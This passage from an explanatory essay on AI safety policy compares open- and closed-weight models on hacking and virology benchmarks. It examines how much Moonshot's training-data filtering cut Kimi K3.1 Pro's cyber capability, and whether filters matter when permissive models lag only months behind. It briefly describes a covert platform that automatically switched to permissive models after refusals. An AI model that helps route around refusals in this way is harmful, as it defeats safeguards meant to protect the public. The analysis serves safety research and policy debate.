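| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, and anyone who downloads the released model still gets a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, twice the uncut model's 9.5%, but that probably matters little to an attacker who can choose among many targets and needs only one success.

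The fall was probably so small for two reasons. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from two later stages of training. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, never saw the documents that the filter removed.

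The other reason is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in few documents, and less well on broad tendencies that a model can learn from many kinds of text. A laboratory method for one virus is closer to a precise fact, so the Kimi result is weak evidence against filtering biology data. It is still a good reason to distrust any developer that announces a filter without measuring its effect.

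Moonshot's limited goal was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro scored just below DeepSeek's model, which people could already download, and would have scored nearly five points above it without the filtering. The filtering did not make the model safe, but it kept the best open-weight score in this comparison from rising.

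### Do strict filters matter if open-weight models are close behind?

An attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT turns away can try a more permissive model. The covert platform in Anthropic's chikungunya case did this automatically, and anyone can download an open-weight model. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed ones, and argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable, permissive alternatives are freely available. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the gap in hacking, where AISI tested two leading open-weight models, is four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Lawfare argues that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

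On written tests of biology, the objection is partly right. The table compares the best open-weight scores from Reflection's tests with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio tested with its filters off:

| Test | Best open-weight model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | about 54% |
| World-Class Bio | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 68% |

Open-weight models seem to have caught up on troubleshooting virology experiments, but a closed model remains well ahead on knowledge that only a few specialists have. The comparison is rough because Reflection left out the virology questions with images and used its own judges for World-Class Bio.

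One reply to the objection is that a delay of a few months has value. Suppose closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models reach it in June. Filters on the closed models limit access to that ability for five months. By June the closed models may have newer abilities, and the filters will still limit access to those. Thinking Machines makes a related point about releasing weights in stages, which is that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as defences improve. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer, so a five-month delay gives less protection in biology.

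Another reply is that open-weight models don't all know the same things. American and British agencies tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never reached the final goal of running its own code, whereas the strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than its estimates for other models because it depends on this one test.

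The Decoder connects the weak result to an accusation by the US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If that is true, Fable's filters may also have limited what K3 learned about hacking, because the copied answers would have contained little about it. But K3 had the best World-Class Bio score of the 13 open-weight models even though Fable also blocked most biology, so K3 must have learned its biology in other ways.

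Such differences can also disappear quickly. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score about three months after K3's weights were released, even with the cuts. The differences are already small in biology, where scores on the pathogen test fall within a narrow range. Data filtering could widen them again, but an attacker will pick the most helpful model available, so one capable unfiltered model would undo most of the benefit. A developer that filters its data when others don't mainly avoids making the situation worse.

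The objection is therefore a good argument against only some strict filters. By the cost rule for classifiers, blocking a virology question in ChatGPT is hard to justify if people can download a model that answers it equally well. Blocking research abilities that no open-weight model has matched can prevent much more harm, at least until one does.
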